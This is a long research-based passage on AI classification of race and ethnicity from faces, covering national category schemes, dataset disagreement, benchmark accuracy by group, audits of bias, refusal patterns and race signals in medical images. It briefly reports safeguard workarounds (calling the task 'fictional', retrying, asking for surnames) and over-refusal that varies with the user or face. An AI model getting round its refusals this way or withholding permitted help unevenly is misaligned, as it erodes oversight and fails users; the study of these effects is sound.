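The lists also differ in how they classify people with parents from two groups. In 1977 OMB told agencies to choose the category that best reflected a mixed person's "recognition in his community", which amounts to classification by observers. Since 1997 people have been able to tick several boxes. Brazil has a single word for mixture, "parda", which IBGE's *Pessoas de cor ou raça parda (%)* defines to include any combination of white, black, brown and Indigenous. The form in England and Wales separates people with a Black Caribbean parent from those with a Black African parent, a distinction that a face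 could not show.

### The same category names with different contents

Two lists of categories can use the same words with different meanings. Zaid Khan and Yun Fu tested this in *One Label, One Billion Faces* with four labelled photo collections, FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four sort faces into White, Black, East Asian and South Asian, although the names vary slightly and Khan and Fu had to merge FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian groups.

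Khan and Fu trained four neural networks of the same design, each on 80% of the faces in a different collection. Each network learned to imitate the people who had labelled its photographs. All four could then classify the same faces, and any disagreement between them would show how far the collections differed.

Every network matched the labels less often on other collections than on the one it was trained on. The BFW network matched 90% of the labels for BFW faces held out of training, but averaged 72% on the other three collections. The FairFace network dropped less, from 86% to 81%. Different ideas of race could cause these drops, but so could a lack of variety in the training faces. BFW's 20,000 photographs show only 800 people, so its network trained on a narrow range of faces.

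To separate the two explanations, Khan and Fu split each collection into three parts and trained a network on each part. If the problem were too few faces, networks trained on a third of the data should have disagreed more. But on average, three networks from the same collection agreed with each other 3% to 9% more than the four networks trained on different full collections, depending on whose faces they judged. LAOFIW was the exception.

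Khan and Fu conclude that the photo collections encode conflicting rules for assigning race. Their experiment only partly supports this. The differences are small, and photographs from one source also tend to have similar lighting, pose and image quality, which could make networks trained on them give matching labels for reasons unrelated to race.

Khan and Fu measured agreement on each category with Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two judges. White was the least consistent category, at 0.615, followed by South Asian at 0.645, East Asian at 0.73 and Black at 0.78. The lowest score for any category in any collection was 0.44, for the faces that FairFace's annotators had labelled White.

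American interviewers and clerks, by contrast, matched White people's own answers about 98% of the time. The two results are not directly comparable. Most people in the American surveys were White, so a clerk who wrote "White" by default would usually have been right. The networks classified faces from across the world and had to separate White from South Asian, with no category for anyone in between.

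Khan and Fu also collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups. The four networks agreed almost perfectly about Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but much less about Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and Baloch people from western South Asia (0.35). Khan and Fu infer that the collections contain stereotypes. On this view, networks agree about who is Black because the photographs labelled Black show a narrow range of people, most of whom look more like Gambians than Ethiopians. Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, so the scores are rough, but the gap between Koreans and Filipinos is large.

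BFW and RFW have several photographs of each person. In every category, the networks labeled many people consistently but gave others conflicting labels in picture after picture. Someone whom one system misclassifies therefore can't expect a better photograph to solve the problem.

This four-part scheme has no category for the Lebanese woman, and Khan and Fu say it is unclear where people from the Middle East or North Africa should go. Each network would assign her to a category anyway, and if the networks' disagreements about Sardinians are a guide, they would often assign her to different ones.

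### The same face in two countries

People who grew up in different countries also sort the same faces differently. Jacqueline Chen and colleagues (2018), in *To Be or Not to Be (Black or Multiracial or White)*, ran three experiments in the United States and Brazil. In one, a person's racial ancestry influenced how Americans categorised that person but not how Brazilians did. In another, Brazilians relied more on skin tone and Americans more on other facial features.

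In the remaining experiment, Chen and colleagues suggested to participants that the racial hierarchy was under threat. Americans then drew the line between Black and White more strictly, while Brazilians did not. So observers' categories can depend on what they are thinking about as well as on where they live.

These results affect what a chatbot should say about a woman with one Black and one White parent. An American user who learns about her parents may change the label, but a Brazilian user may not, because the photograph already shows the features they judge by. Poor lighting could mislead the Brazilian more, since it alters skin tone more than the shape of a face. A chatbot trained mostly on American captions might also give Brazilians a label that few of their neighbours would use.

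Chen and colleagues studied one racial boundary in two countries. Their experiments give good reason to doubt that observers everywhere would classify faces the same way, but they can't show how Norwegians and Lebanese would classify a face from Beirut.

People give a much wider range of answers when they have no list to choose from. The anthropologist Marvin Harris reported in 1970 that 100 Brazilians gave 492 different racial descriptions of 72 drawings of faces, which combined a few types of skin, hair, nose and lips. Most Brazilians can use the five official words when a form requires it, but those words leave out much of the variety in how they describe race.

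### Who may overrule a person's own answer

In 1997 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) called self-identification the preferred method for recording ethnicity "except in instances where observer identification is more practical", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Applied to a chatbot, the exception would cover almost every request, because a user can rarely ask a stranger in a photograph. But OMB wrote it for agencies that need figures for purposes such as civil rights enforcement. Most chatbot users have no such need, so convenience alone does not justify guessing.

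Under the stricter 2024 revision, agencies should let people report their own race or ethnicity wherever possible. Where that is impossible, OMB allows agencies to ask someone who knows the person, use existing records or rely on an observer's best judgement. Agencies that publish survey statistics must record which method they used. Agencies that rely on observation need not collect detailed groups such as Lebanese or Korean, and OMB encourages them to use only the seven broad categories.

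A government that prefers people's own answers can also stop asking for them. In September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed dropping race from the 2030 census form, saying the count should be "colorblind". Every US census since 1790 has included race, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The Bureau could still ask about race in other surveys and take race data from government records. Contreras's *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (2026) reports that civil rights advocates object because officials rather than respondents would then determine people's race. The Bureau has not said whether records would replace people's own answers.

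Brazil has gone furthest in letting officials decide how people are classified. A 2012 law reserves places at federal universities for applicants from state schools, and some of those places for people who declare themselves preta (black), parda (brown) or Indigenous. After complaints that white applicants were lying, many universities set up panels to check these declarations, a procedure called "heteroidentificação" (identification by others). In a 2017 case about similar quotas for government jobs, the Supreme Court accepted such checks provided they respect people's dignity and allow them to contest the result.

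Under federal rules issued in 2018 for those jobs, a panel of five people considers only the applicant's appearance, not family photographs or the race of grandparents. The panel films the session and must explain a rejection. If there is reasonable doubt about how the applicant looks, it should accept the applicant's own declaration. An applicant who fails can appeal to a second panel.

The argument for the panels is the same as Airbnb's for measuring perceived race. If Brazilians discriminate by appearance, places meant to offset discrimination should go to people whose appearance exposes them to it. Under this rule, someone with one Black and one White parent can be parda on the census and fail the panel because she looks White. The US federal standard avoids this conflict because OMB does not allow its categories to decide who is eligible for a federal programme, so officials have little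 reason to dispute a person's answer.

Panels have had particular trouble with photographs. In 2007 the University of Brasília, which then judged applicants from pictures, accepted one of two identical twins under its quota and rejected the other. It reversed the rejection after press coverage. In 2024 Brazilian newspapers reported a similar dispute at the University of São Paulo, a state university with its own quotas. The university had assessed some applicants from a photograph and then a short video call, and others in person. A court ordered it to keep a place for a rejected law applicant.

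Other people fail because the panel uses a narrower definition of the category than the official one. Rocha, Guilherme and Marsico (2025), in *Heteroidentificação racial no Brasil*, point out that someone can be parda through Indigenous ancestry, since the census definition includes any mixture. A panel looking for Black features could reject someone with white and Indigenous parents, even if that person had filled in the form correctly.

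The panels therefore offer little support for letting a chatbot classify people. They decide whether applicants qualify for a benefit they have requested. Each panel has five members, a presumption in the applicant's favour and an appeal process, yet courts still overturn some of their decisions. A chatbot judging a stranger's photograph has none of these safeguards, although much less usually depends on its answer.

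### Five ways to choose the list

The simplest rule is for the company running the system to write one list of categories and use it everywhere. This helps auditors most, because they can measure errors only when the categories stay fixed. Users can also learn what the labels mean if the company publishes them. The rule works badly for people the list leaves out, such as a Native Hawaiian man under FairFace's seven categories, and for users in countries where the categories make little sense. *One Label, One Billion Faces* calls the spread of rich countries' racial categories through datasets a "potentially dangerous form of cultural export".

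If the system followed the scheme of the user's country instead, a user in London would read "Arab" and one in São Paulo "branca" about the same photograph. This suits questions about perception, since the user usually wants to know how people nearby would see the woman, but official categories are a poor guide to that. She is White under the categories the Census Bureau still uses, although experiments by Maghbouleh and colleagues suggest that many Americans would not see her that way. A blind user in France would get no answer. The woman would also lose control over how she is labelled, because the label would depend on who is looking at her.

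Using the classification scheme of the pictured person's country would keep the meaning the categories have where she lives. A Brazilian woman who calls herself parda would not be labeled "Black" because an American company wrote the list. This helps most when a caption gives the country, as in a news photograph. Otherwise, the system has to guess her nationality before choosing a scheme, and a migrant may have ties to two countries that classify her differently. The rule would be dangerous in some countries. In China, a system following it would distinguish Uyghurs from other people, like the software that Chinese police bought.

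The pictured person benefits most if the system uses only her own description of her ethnicity. If the user or a caption reports that she calls herself Lebanese, the system can repeat this without inferring anything from her face. The Cooper Hewitt museum follows a similar rule. Most photographs of strangers come without such a description, so the system would usually have to decline to state an ethnicity. The rule would also prevent the system from producing statistics on perceived ethnicity.

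A system without a fixed list of categories could answer in whatever words seem to fit, such as "Levantine" or "perhaps Lebanese or Greek". This would help people who fall between official categories and users who want more detail than "Middle Eastern", but researchers can't easily count answers as varied as those Harris collected. The system also wouldn't be neutral, because its vocabulary would come from the captions it had learned from. In practice, it would still have a list, but one that nobody had written down or could inspect.

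The best categories depend on the request. If the woman at the bus stop has described her own ethnicity and that description is known, a system should use it. If a user asks how others would see her, it should use words that are common where those observers live, which may differ from the official ones. An operator that compiles statistics needs one published list of categories. OMB's advice about visual observation is also worth following, because even people looking at someone in person can usually justify only a broad category. For this woman, that category might be "Middle Eastern", but "Lebanese" would need other evidence, such as a caption or her own word.

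## How accurate the machines are, and for whom

Most published figures for how accurately programs label race come from one set of photographs, FairFace.

### What a FairFace score measures

A FairFace score shows how often a program agrees with the online workers who labelled the faces, not with how the people pictured describe themselves. On the 10,954 test photographs, picking categories at random would score about 14%, and always answering "White" would score 19%.

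Kärkkäinen and Joo first labelled 7,125 randomly chosen faces to estimate the racial mix in each country's photographs, then adjusted how many they took from each country. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped taking photographs from the United States and Europe. Their collection therefore probably contains few Asian Americans or Black Europeans, although chatbot users will often ask about such people.

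### Scores since 2024

In October 2024 AlDahoul and colleagues published FairFace scores for several vision-language models. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the workers' label for 76.4% of the test photographs when East and Southeast Asian counted as one category. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 68.9% and the open model LLaVA-NeXT 64.9%. GPT-4o's score fell to 68% with seven categories, which separate the two Asian groups.

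The 8.4-point loss in accuracy amounts to about 920 photographs. If GPT-4o's other answers stayed the same, it put roughly 31% of the 2,965 East and Southeast Asian faces in the wrong one of those two groups.

AlDahoul and colleagues also trained PaliGemma, a small Google model, on FairFace's training photographs. It then scored 75.7% with seven categories, well above GPT-4o. Some of that lead may come from learning the workers' labelling habits. Kärkkäinen and Joo labelled the training and test photographs by the same procedure, so PaliGemma could learn where those workers drew the line between White and Latino, an advantage GPT-4o lacked.

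The choice of test set can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of model. Before that extra training, PaliGemma scored 68.1% on FairFace with six categories and 87.1% on UTKFace with five. UTKFace puts Latino, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people into a single group, which makes up 7% of its photographs. Latino and Middle Eastern faces make up 26% of FairFace's test set and are hard for programs to classify. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) reports a higher figure, 95.84%, on a collection with only four ethnicity classes. The researchers trained a separate classifier on image features computed by a vision-language model, which is a different task from asking a chatbot.

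Scores on multiple-choice tests also depend on which wrong answers the testers offer. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 models on questions with four options each. In a small experiment on age in FairFace photographs, one model got 88% right when the wrong options were random and 53% when they were close to the right one.

On the race questions in the full test, LLaVA-OneVision, an open model with 72 billion parameters, scored 67.8%, while GPT-4o scored 30%, barely better than random guessing. Narayan and colleagues attributed GPT-4o's poor results on questions about age, gender and race to its frequent refusals, which they counted as wrong answers. AlDahoul and colleagues had avoided refusals by calling the task "hypothetical" and "fictional" in the prompt. Much of the gap between GPT-4o's scores of 30% and 76% therefore reflects how often it answered.

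GPT-4o came out in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. More recent scores cover small open models. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested nine of them on 1,988 FairFace photographs, 284 per category. Three write their answers from left to right, as most chatbots do. The other six are diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and fill in words over several passes.

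InternVL2.5, a left-to-right model with 8 billion parameters, scored highest, at 69.3%, close to GPT-4o's 68% on the full test set. The best diffusion model, Dream-VL, reached 68.1% and the worst, MMaDA, 23.8%. The strongest current models probably do better than any of these but are unlikely to get close to 100%, because people asked to label the same faces disagree with each other.

### Accuracy by group

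Most of the errors involve faces from a few groups. The table shows the share of faces in each category that a program labelled the same way as the annotators. The three columns use different photographs, so comparing groups within a column is safer than comparing programs across columns.

| Annotators' label | FairFace's own classifier, on outside photographs (2019) | PaliGemma trained on FairFace (2024) | InternVL2.5 (2026) |
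|---|---|---|---|
| White | 92.8% | 81% | 79.9% |
| Black | 81.5% | 91% | 90.1% |
| East Asian | 76.4% | 80% | 91.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 74.2% | 72% | 57.8% |
| Indian | 61.1% | 79% | 70.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.6% | 66% | 41.5% |
| Latino | 24.7% | 58% | 53.5% |

Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their classifier on 21,000 faces from tweets, news outlets and pictures of protests, which online workers had labelled. Its average accuracy was 81.5%, but White faces made up much of the test set. The classifier matched the label for only about a quarter of the faces that workers called Latino.

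Programs tend to mislabel faces from groups that are harder to classify as members of similar groups. Atabuzzaman and Thomas found that LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, gave the label East Asian to 73% of the faces that annotators had labelled Southeast Asian. Of the faces annotators had labelled Middle Eastern, it labelled 45% White and only 22% Middle Eastern.

Some of these errors could be the annotators' fault, since Latino and Southeast Asian faces overlap in appearance with other groups. Atabuzzaman and Thomas argue that this can't explain most of them. They compared two diffusion models trained in the same way but built on different language models. One labelled 63% of Latino faces and 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. The other labelled only 42% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian, and most often labelled Latino faces as Indian or White. Faulty labels would have pushed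 both models in the same direction, so at least one of them must have been making many errors of its own.

Programs also use more than the face. Atabuzzaman and Thomas ran every test twice, once with pictures cropped tightly around the face and once with some of the background left in. The background raised InternVL2.5's match rate from 19% to 42% for Southeast Asian faces and from 52% to 70% for Indian faces. It lowered the rate slightly for White and Black faces. (The table shows the results with background.)

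A chatbot normally receives the whole photograph, so the wider crop is closer to ordinary use. But the way FairFace sampled countries may make the background unusually helpful. If most of its Southeast Asian faces come from photographs taken in Southeast Asia, a model can gain accuracy by recognising the setting. The setting would not help it classify a Vietnamese woman at a bus stop in Oslo, and could mislead it about a Norwegian tourist in Hanoi.

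### Audits of gender, matching and harmful labels

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify faces as male or female, using about 1,000 official portraits of politicians grouped by skin tone and gender. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but stayed under 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, according to *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024). The best-known audits of face analysis, including this one, did not test ethnicity labels.

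When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested the same three companies' programs for a 2019 paper, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-matching programs, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. These programs can mistake two people for one, which is called a false match, or fail to match two photographs of the same person. NIST's 2019 report on more than 100 commercial systems found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. A 2022 NIST report confirmed that large differences persisted, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026).

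In their own March 2026 benchmark, Öztürk and colleagues tested whether vision-language models have the same problem. They showed nine small open models pairs of photographs and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that both showed the same person. They dropped one model because it gave only two different scores, and compared the rest at the threshold where false matches and missed matches were equally common overall.

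Error rates usually differed more by ethnicity than by gender. In FaceLLM, the most accurate model and the only one specialised in faces, the highest false match rate for any ethnic group was 1.53 times the lowest. The ratio between women and men was 1.02. On a broader measure of inequality, the ethnic gap was larger than the gender gap in six of the eight models.

Part of the difference may come from the benchmark's design, which compared four ethnic groups but only two genders. The gap between the best and worst of four groups will usually be wider than the gap between two, even by chance. The three smaller ethnic groups also had only 670 to 800 comparisons each, against 5,000 for the group the benchmark calls Caucasian.

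The group with the most errors differed between the two collections of test photographs. Five of the eight models did worst on Caucasian faces in one collection, but all eight did worst on African faces in the other. There, FaceLLM's error rate was 35% on African faces and 21% on Asian faces.

Birhane and colleagues' audit has "Evaluating Racial Classification" in its subtitle, but it mainly tested whether models matched people's portraits with insulting descriptions. It covered 14 CLIP-type models, which match pictures with text. Some were trained on LAION-400M and others on a version with about 2 billion images. Each model matched each of 597 portraits with the best fit among eight descriptions: a human being, an animal, three kinds of ape, a thief, a criminal and a suspicious person.

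The largest models labelled men "criminal" far more often when trained on more data. The share given that label rose from 12% to 77% for Black men, from 2% to 71% for Latino men, from 8% to 61% for White men and from 0% to 29% for Asian men. The smaller models used the label less often when trained on more data. One of them applied it to 89% of Black men after training on the smaller dataset and 49% after training on the larger one.

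Birhane and colleagues warn that changing the wording or the choice of labels could easily reverse such results. "Human being" was the only harmless label, and captions rarely describe anyone that way, so the exact percentages mean little. The differences between racial groups are harder to dismiss, because every portrait had a plain background and everyone wore the same grey T-shirt.

### Whether unequal error carries over to ethnicity

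The main reason to expect the same inequality in ethnicity labels is that these programs learn from similar photographs, in which some groups are scarce. Kärkkäinen and Joo found support for this explanation in gender labels. They trained the same type of network on several face collections and tested each version on the same photographs from outside those collections. The version trained on LFWA+, in which most faces are White, recognised 97% of Black men as men but only 43% of Black women as women. The version trained on FairFace recognised 96% of the men and 92% of the women.

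The network trained on LFWA+ also matched the workers' race label more often for White faces (97%) than for others (35%). Training on FairFace's balanced photographs nearly removed the gap between White and other faces for gender but left a large one for race. The FairFace network classified gender correctly for 96% of White faces and 95% of others, and it matched the race label for 93% of White faces and 64% of others.

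A shortage of training photographs can't explain the remaining gap. FairFace's training set has 13,367 faces labelled Latino and 12,233 labelled Black, yet after training on them, PaliGemma matched the label for 58% of Latino test faces and 91% of Black ones. The category itself is a more likely explanation. Latino people may have European, African, Indigenous or Asian ancestry, or several of these, so however many photographs a model trains on, the faces in this category will have less in common with each other and more in common with faces in other categories.

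The audits are therefore a poor guide to which groups will get the worst ethnicity labels. *Gender Shades* found the most errors for darker-skinned women, and all the models in the 2026 matching benchmark did worst on African faces in one of its two collections. Yet Black faces are among those that programs most often label as the annotators did. Overall, Kärkkäinen and Joo's race classifier matched the annotators' label about equally often for women (81.6%) and men (81.5%). Someone relying on the audits would worry about the label "Black" and overlook "Latino" and "Southeast Asian", where errors are much more common.

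Those audits also covered more than accuracy. A program can identify a Black man's race correctly and still match his picture to the word "criminal".

### From annotators' guesses to people's own answers

Few researchers have scored machine labels against self-identification. Birhane and colleagues did so in an appendix, using portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had chosen their own race from four options: Asian, Black, Latin and White. The subjects had also consented to the photographs and been paid.

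OpenAI's original CLIP model labelled 23 of the 56 women who identified as Latina (41%) as Asian women. A model trained on LAION-400M made the same mistake for 7 of the women, and one trained on the 2-billion-image version did so for 10. For the 52 Latino men, the corresponding numbers were 4 and 6. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the error got worse with more data, but the increase was only three women and two men. OpenAI's model was also trained on about 400 million images, so the choice of images seems to have mattered more than their number.

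The researchers suggest that the models were reacting to epicanthic folds, folds of skin at the inner corner of the eye that people often associate with East Asians. One study they cite found such folds in half of the Latino people it examined.

Where nobody has run such a test, one can estimate the result from two agreement rates. Suppose a program matches annotators' labels for 95% of the people in every group, a far higher rate than for any group in the table above. Suppose also that annotators match people's own answers as often as the neighbours, landlords and clerks in the American records did. If the program's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', multiplying the two rates gives the share of people for whom the program, the annotators and the person all agree.

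| How people identify | Observers match their answer | Product with 95% | Lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98% (neighbours and other proxies) | 93% | 93–97% |
| Black | 94% (proxies) | 89% | 89–99% |
| Asian | 88% (proxies) | 84% | 83–93% |
| American Indian | 62% (proxies) | 59% | 57–67% |
| American Indian | 32% (hospital staff) | 30% | 27–37% |

The product slightly understates how often the program matches people's own answers, because the program can disagree with the annotators and happen to agree with the person. The last column drops the assumption that the program's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. At worst, the program's mistakes all fall on people whom the annotators labelled as they label themselves, and the match rate is the sum of the two rates minus one. At best, the two sets of mistakes overlap as favourably as possible, and the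 match rate is one minus the difference between the two rates.

So even a program that reproduced 95% of annotators' labels would agree with at most two-thirds of American Indians about their own identity, and perhaps with only about a third. Imitating annotators more closely would not fix this, because a program that matched them perfectly would agree with American Indians only as often as the annotators do, 62% or 32% of the time.

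The calculation is less informative for programs that match annotators less often. InternVL2.5 matched the annotators' label for 54% of Latino faces, and in the American telephone survey 63% of Hispanic people said that others saw them as Hispanic. The product is 34%, but the possible range is 17% to 91%, because a program that often disagrees with annotators might be right where they are wrong. That seems unlikely for a program that has learned mostly from other people's descriptions of faces.

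Two of the assumptions favor the program. The proxies knew the people they described, while annotators see only photographs. FairFace's list also has no category for American Indians, so a program that uses it would match none of them, whatever its score.

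## What refusals and hedged answers do in practice

Accuracy scores measure only the answers a model gives. Chatbots also refuse questions and add caveats to their answers, and in tests they have done both less consistently than the policies call for.

### Refusals that vary with the face

*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) audited six vision-language models by asking each the same questions about pictures of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people. An image generator made ten pictures per group, such as an Asian woman jogging in a park. The researchers discarded pictures in which the person's group was ambiguous, so the test probably excluded people like the woman at the bus stop. They asked each model ten questions about each picture and collected ten answers to each question, for 1,000 answers per group.

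None of the questions mentioned race. Six asked about appearance or setting ("Describe this person"), and four invited a judgement ("What kind of personality might this person have?"). Liao and colleagues counted as refusals blank replies, statements that the model could not describe the person, and disclaimers about not judging by appearance that came without an answer.

| Model | Asian | Hispanic | White | Middle Eastern | Black |
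|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 60.5% | 58.3% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 41.4% | 36.6% | 37.5% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Two of the models refused often, and both did so most for Asian people and next most for Hispanic people. The other three refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Phi-3.5-Vision refused more often for White people than for Black or Middle Eastern people, so the two models did not simply treat minorities differently from White people.

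Some of these refusals were reasonable. About half of Qwen2-VL's were disclaimers, which are a good reply to a question about a stranger's personality. But a disclaimer is no more appropriate for an Asian face than for a Black one. Nearly two-thirds of Phi-3.5-Vision's refusals were flat refusals such as "I cannot describe this person", which would give a blind user no description at all.

Uneven refusals also distort counts. Suppose someone ran Qwen2-VL on 100 pictures of Asian people and 100 of Black people and tallied the answers. At the rates above, the model would answer for about 49 of the Asian people and 65 of the Black people, so Asian people would make up 43% of the tally instead of half.

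The exact sizes of the gaps are not very reliable. With ten pictures per group, each picture accounts for ten percentage points, so two unusual pictures could produce a gap of 15 points. Liao and colleagues found that the gaps persisted with ten real FairFace photographs per group, but they don't report refusal rates for those photographs. The models are also old and mostly small. Five have eight billion parameters or fewer, and the version of GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024. The audit is evidence that refusals can be uneven, but it provides little evidence of how uneven they are in current chatbots.

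A model can also decline to make an inference without refusing to answer. When the researchers asked what positive qualities a Black person in a picture had, LLaVA-NeXT described the person's physical features in evaluative terms. InternVL2 also answered, but added that nobody can infer personality from an image. InternVL2's refusal rate was below 1% for every group.

### Refusals that vary with the user

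*Refusal as Silence* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4V's refusals depended on who the user claimed to be. An earlier version of the study, *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (2024), gives detailed figures. The researchers took 630 single-face images from YouTube and TikTok posts about vaccination and climate change and asked GPT-4V to classify each person as female or male. In most versions of the prompt, the user first stated their own race and said they were a woman, a man, transgender or non-binary.

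GPT-4V refused 42% of requests from users who said they were transgender and 31% from users who said they were non-binary, averaged over five races. It refused less than 18% of the time for any user who said they were a man or a woman. Refusal rates also varied by race, but not consistently. Among transgender users, the rate was highest for those who said they were White (56%), while among non-binary users it was highest for those who said they were Black (40%).

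Every user asked about the same faces, so concern for the people pictured cannot explain these differences, and saying that one is transgender doesn't suggest a malicious purpose. GPT-4V may have learned to avoid questions with only two gender options when talking to people whom such a question might offend. That would be tactful, but those users still got less help with the same task. The prompts may also have contributed, because they asked GPT-4V to complete the user's own answer ("my response is"), and the model may have been less likely to answer on behalf of some users.

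The task was about gender, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4V. But newer models' refusals also vary with how a person is described. *Hearsay* (2026) tested versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on requests to diagnose a patient from a medical image that nobody had attached, so the right response was always to refuse rather than invent a diagnosis. Whether a model refused depended on the patient's stated demographics in six of nine combinations of model and image type. The link was strongest for Claude on skin images, at 0.92 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). But Claude refused every request about an MRI scan.

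### Inference without a stated label

A refusal rule controls what a model tells the user, but the model may still infer the trait and use it in other answers. Datta and colleagues measured this gap in image models that would not say whether a person was gay but would redraw a face to make the person look gay. The models refused more than 90% of the time, even when shown two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay.

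The models refused requests to redraw a face far less often, though these requests named an ethnicity as well as a sexual orientation. Google's model refused about one in a thousand. OpenAI's model still refused 17% to 30% after five tries, depending on which collection the faces came from. It often refused a request on one try and carried out the same request on another, so a user could get past many refusals by trying again. A separate program could tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

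In the next step of the experiment, Datta and co-workers gave the redrawn pictures back to the models without saying how they had been made, and asked for a short sketch of the person as a character in a novel. Common surnames included Chen, Tanaka and Park for pictures redrawn to look Asian, and Torres, Ramirez and Alvarez for those redrawn to look Hispanic. Chen is a Chinese name, Tanaka Japanese and Park Korean, so the surnames implied something more specific than "Asian", and the models gave them without hedging.

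The pictures had exaggerated features because the models had drawn them to fit a category, and a novelist might want such a name. The surnames therefore can't show how well the models would guess from an ordinary photograph, but they do show that a user can get a guess about ethnicity by asking for something else, such as a surname.

Whether a model refuses also depends on how the question is asked. Phi-3.5-Vision, which refused most often in the audit by Liao and co-workers, was one of the three models that Girrbach and colleagues used to label perceived race in LAION-400M. Their prompt listed the categories and included a "cannot tell" option. They kept only labels on which all three models agreed, and about 335,000 of those were "Black", so Phi-3.5-Vision must have answered "Black" at least that many times.

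*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) examined the internal states of three open models and also found that the image kept influencing their output even as those states moved towards a refusal.

### Race in medical images

Medical images provide the clearest evidence that a model can hold information about race that nobody asked for, because doctors can't see it in the same images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict whether patients called themselves Black, White or Asian, mainly using chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients from three collections.

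The study measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC. For the label "Black", this is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The networks' AUCs were 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they had trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from the other two collections. AUCs were 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

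The researchers then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A network given only one-ninth of an X-ray usually did almost as well as one given the whole image. Networks also did well on X-rays filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

These networks were trained on race labels, so the results show that the signal exists, but not that an ordinary diagnostic program picks it up. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021), tested that as well. The researchers trained one network to detect disease and another to recognise the same patient in different X-rays, without giving either any race labels. They then froze each network and trained only a new final layer to predict race from what the network computed. The AUCs for Black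 patients were 0.86 and 0.83, respectively.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also tested whether race could be predicted from the internal numbers of CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with clinical reports. On 480 X-rays, a simple classifier using those numbers identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging did barely better than chance. For several conditions, CheXzero was as accurate overall as radiologists, but it had a larger gap between Black and White patients in missed diagnoses. This is consistent with CheXzero using race but doesn't prove it, because a model can contain information that doesn't affect its diagnoses.

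Other studies suggest that the signal sometimes comes from how hospitals make images or which patients they see. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks trained on heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex well at other hospitals, but not race. Their race predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* describes networks that predicted race very accurately from heart MRI scans, but mainly from body fat and image artefacts outside the heart. In Stanford HAI's *Hidden Racial Variables?* (2023), Stanford researcher James Zou points out that two imaging centres may use different machines or train their staff differently, and serve different populations.

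Gichoya and colleagues found that their networks could still identify race from X-rays when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine, which partly addresses the concern that the networks were relying on scanner settings. The source of the signal matters less for a refusal policy, because a program that has picked up on either anatomy or scanner settings can treat patients differently by race even if a rule stops it from stating anyone's race.

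Researchers need to know patients' race to detect such treatment. Gichoya and co-workers recommend that medical image collections include patients' self-reported race so that researchers can compare results between groups. Zou suggests that a program could infer race for the same purpose where records lack it. A ban on all inference would rule out Zou's method as well as a chatbot's guess about a stranger's race.

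### When the group is small

A hedged answer helps only if it reflects how often the guess is right, which depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose that 200 of a town's 10,000 people, or 2%, belong to a certain ethnic group. A program correctly labels 80% of them, or 160 people. It also wrongly gives the label to 3% of the other 9,800, or 294 people. Of the 454 people with the label, 160 belong to the group, so the label is right about 35% of the time (its positive predictive value).

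Other measures make the same program look better than it is. It correctly sorts 97% of the town into members and non-members of the group, but a program that never used the label would get 98% right.

Let *p* be the group's share of the population, *s* the share of its members who get the label, and *f* the share of other people who wrongly get it. The positive predictive value is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table keeps *s* at 80% and *f* at 3% and varies only *p*.

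| Group's share of 10,000 people | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 299 | 12% |
| 2% | 160 | 294 | 35% |
| One-seventh | 1,143 | 257 | 82% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 150 | 96% |

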